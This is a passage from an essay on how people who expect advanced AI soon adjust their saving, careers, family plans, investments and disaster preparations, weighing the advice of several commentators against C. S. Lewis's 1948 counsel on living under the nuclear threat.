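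How easily people can withdraw their money also affects the choice. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10 percent penalty plus income tax. If an employer adds $50 to every $100 a worker pays in, the worker has $135 after the penalty and before tax, still more than the original $100. Even without an employer's contribution, the tax saving cancels the penalty if the saver's tax rate is ten points lower in the year of withdrawal than in the year of paying in. British savers, however, usually cannot touch a private pension before the age of 55 (57 from 2028), so those who fear losing their jobs sooner need some of their savings elsewhere.

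### Careers, children and relationships

The advisers differ as much on other choices. The last column of the table shows what some people have done. They include Henry, an AI researcher in Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, who sees a 50 percent chance that AI will threaten humanity's existence within a few years.

| Choice | Mowshowitz | Todd | Levin | People who changed course |
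|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | Save most of the usual amount | Save more | Spend more before 2050 | Soares stopped, Gleave saves more |
| Career and study | Keep your job, learn to code | Bring forward promotions and moves abroad | Improve your people skills | Krueger turned down well-paid industry jobs |
| Children | Have them | Not on the list | Do not rush | Krueger decided against having any |
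| Health and relationships | Avoid burning out | Build resilience and a community | Avoid physical risks, see elderly relatives | Henry gave up dating |
| Disruption | Stay flexible | Find a safe place outside the cities | Copy precious files to offline drives | Henry builds shelters |

The advice on careers has aged unevenly. When a reader asked for steps that nobody would regret, Mowshowitz suggested learning to code, because if AI removed the demand for coding, "that will be the least of your worries". Since then, entry-level programming jobs have reportedly become scarcer while the rest of the economy has carried on much as before, so a graduate who cannot find one may well consider that their main worry. The advice depended on AI either leaving programmers alone or changing everything at once. By 2025, Todd was addressing a different question, and the topic list for the Future of Life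 Institute podcast *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* recommends skills that are either close to AI or far from it.

Todd's advice to bring goals forward works best for things a person wants anyway and can do early without giving up much. Someone already entitled to apply for citizenship loses little by applying this year instead of in five years, but a student who leaves university to start work sooner gives up much more. Leaving makes sense if the job offer is good and will not last, but a student who leaves only because of a forecast is relying on its date being right. Taking a year's leave is safer if the university will hold the place.

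Levin argues that fear of infertility pushes many women to settle for the wrong partner, and predicts that having a baby in one's forties will be about as routine in the 2030s as having one in one's thirties is now. This prediction is a reason not to panic at 34, but it is a poor reason for a couple who want a child to wait until 44, because they would find out whether it was right only when it was too late to try earlier.

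Mowshowitz advises people to have children even if the world may end, because a short life is better than none and because children give their parents something to protect. He would make an exception only for a very few people whose work on AI risk is unusually important. His advice is a value judgment that no forecast could confirm. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose a child to a high risk of early death could accept all of Mowshowitz's estimates and still reach Krueger's decision. Neither account covers how such a choice feels ten years later.

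Some people make smaller changes. A contributor to the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* sought counselling after coming to expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner, and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. Antidepressants helped. The contributor still saves for retirement but spends more freely, throws more parties for loved ones, donates only to efforts to reduce existential risk, and is moving into AI work. Apart from the career change, the contributor could reverse nearly all of this within a month. Henry's decision to give up relationships is riskier because he will have spent those years alone whether or not the danger passes, and he may regret losing them if it does.

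Levin's advice on health is based partly on expectations about AI, but it makes sense without them. If medicine will soon let people live much longer, a motorcyclist who dies at 35 loses more than the usual 45 years, but 45 years is already a lot to lose. Levin also places more value on time with grandparents because they may die before the new treatments arrive, though most people would be glad of that time anyway.

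### Preparing for disasters

Emergency supplies help in disasters that people can survive, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack that shuts down banks for a week. Kirsch, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considers an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years if governments and companies do not take precautions. A household that agrees could keep some food, water, medicine and cash at home, and make the offline copies that Levin recommends. These preparations are cheap, and they also help in floods and power cuts.

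Shelters are harder to justify, but not absurd. Henry builds his with supplies costing less than $10,000. Suppose a $10,000 shelter is useful only in an engineered pandemic, and its owner values their own survival at $10 million. If the pandemic has a 1 percent chance of happening, the shelter is worth buying if it raises the owner's chance of surviving the pandemic by more than 10 percentage points. If the pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance, the shelter would have to raise the owner's chance of surviving it from zero to 100 percent just to break even. The decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well, and on whether the owner is at home when the pandemic starts.

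Land is more expensive and ties people down. Todd's advice to find a safe place outside the cities protects against unrest or a pandemic, but a family that moves there may be further from jobs, hospitals and friends. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* advises against buying any property, on the grounds that AI will soon give people much more freedom in where and how they live. Each piece of advice suits a different future, and following the wrong one could waste a lot of money. A city family can get much of the same protection from a standing invitation to stay with relatives in the country, which takes only a few visits to keep up.

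### Do good preparations pay off whatever happens?

Todd presents his list as robust, saying the steps would help even if AGI is not close. Mowshowitz says the only steps nobody would regret are those that people should have taken anyway. No preparation helps in every future. A cash reserve, for example, earns less than shares in a boom and is worthless after extinction. A fairer test is how much a person would lose if the future they prepared for never came, and whether they could recover the loss.

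| Preparation | If AI changes little | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, sleep and medical care | The person is healthier | Passes |
| Friendships and community | The person has more friends | Passes |
| Cash for six months' spending | The money is still there, minus some lost returns | Passes |
| Well-informed contacts | They still give useful advice | Passes, if the contacts do not all think alike |
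| Large holdings of AI shares | They may fall sharply | Bet on AI companies' profits |
| Rural land bought as a refuge | The owner has a remote house that may be slow to sell | Bet on disorder that people can survive |
| Large debts taken on to invest | The debts fall due anyway | Bet on a boom that comes in time |
| Leaving university early | The person has no degree | Bet on AI arriving before the degree pays off |

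People can also act on the items that pass without knowing when AI will arrive. These items help in a wage collapse too, because a friend may know of a job and a reserve gives time to look for one. But they compete with each other for time and money, so more of any one is not always better, and keeping ten years' spending in cash is also a bet.

A bet can still be reasonable. Gleave owns shares in AI infrastructure companies and chip makers, including CoreWeave and Micron, and keeps about half of his investments in broad global funds. If AI matters less than he expects, the shares will lose money, but he will have many years of earnings ahead to replace it. If AI takes his job, the shares may have risen. The shares are therefore a form of insurance, as long as the companies he picked profit and governments let shareholders keep the gains.

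The insurance suits some people much better than others. If half of a person's savings are in AI shares and those shares fall by 80 percent, the person loses 40 percent of their savings. Someone aged 30 can recover from that, but someone aged 60 probably can't. Workers at AI companies may lose their jobs and their investments in the same crash. Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds that buying shares in AI companies that need funding helps them build dangerous systems faster. Gulf News points out that people who want some exposure to AI without choosing companies may already have it, because an ordinary diversified fund includes many businesses that use AI.

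### Living under a threat

The oldest advice in this debate comes from C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about nuclear weapons, "On Living in an Atomic Age". The Christian writer Michael Sacasas cited the essay in a September 2026 NPR interview, transcribed in WBOI's *AI has sparked anxiety*. Lewis wrote that if a bomb was going to destroy everyone, they should be doing sensible, human things when it came, such as working, bathing the children or playing tennis. He added that bombs might break people's bodies but "need not dominate our minds".

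Lewis's advice does not depend on a forecast. The RAND employees who skipped their pensions lost money because the bomb did not fall. The people who went on playing tennis lost nothing, and if it had fallen, they would have had a better time beforehand. Soares disagrees with Mowshowitz about pensions but agrees with Lewis. He told his interviewer that people have always lived under the threat of plague and war, and his advice was to "do what you can and then you live a good life".

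Sacasas adds that the ordinary activities Lewis recommended, such as work and conversation, are among those people are now tempted to hand over to AI. Sacasas considers this a more immediate threat than catastrophe, because people could give up much of what makes life worth living even if no catastrophe occurs.

An obvious objection is that if everyone had played tennis, nobody would have negotiated the treaties that limited nuclear weapons. But people with no role in such work can also feel a duty to be afraid. Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026) describes how its London writer spent six months scrolling through warnings about AI, anxious and afraid, and accepted this as necessary to stay informed.

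Defenders of Lewis can reply that Lewis's list includes work, and that the work of a diplomat or a safety researcher is to address the danger. Mowshowitz makes a similar exception for people whose actions affect the risk and adds that they will do more good if they also stay healthy, solvent and sane. Soares appears to live this way. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he works full time to prevent the outcome he fears and does not regard it as inevitable.

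The exception probably covers more people now than it did in 1948. Few of Lewis's readers could have joined a nuclear weapons programme or changed its course, whereas many people today can apply for a job in AI safety, donate to the field, or press their government to regulate AI companies. Most of these tasks take limited time. Reading up on the issue and writing to a politician, for example, takes an evening and leaves time for ordinary activities such as tennis.
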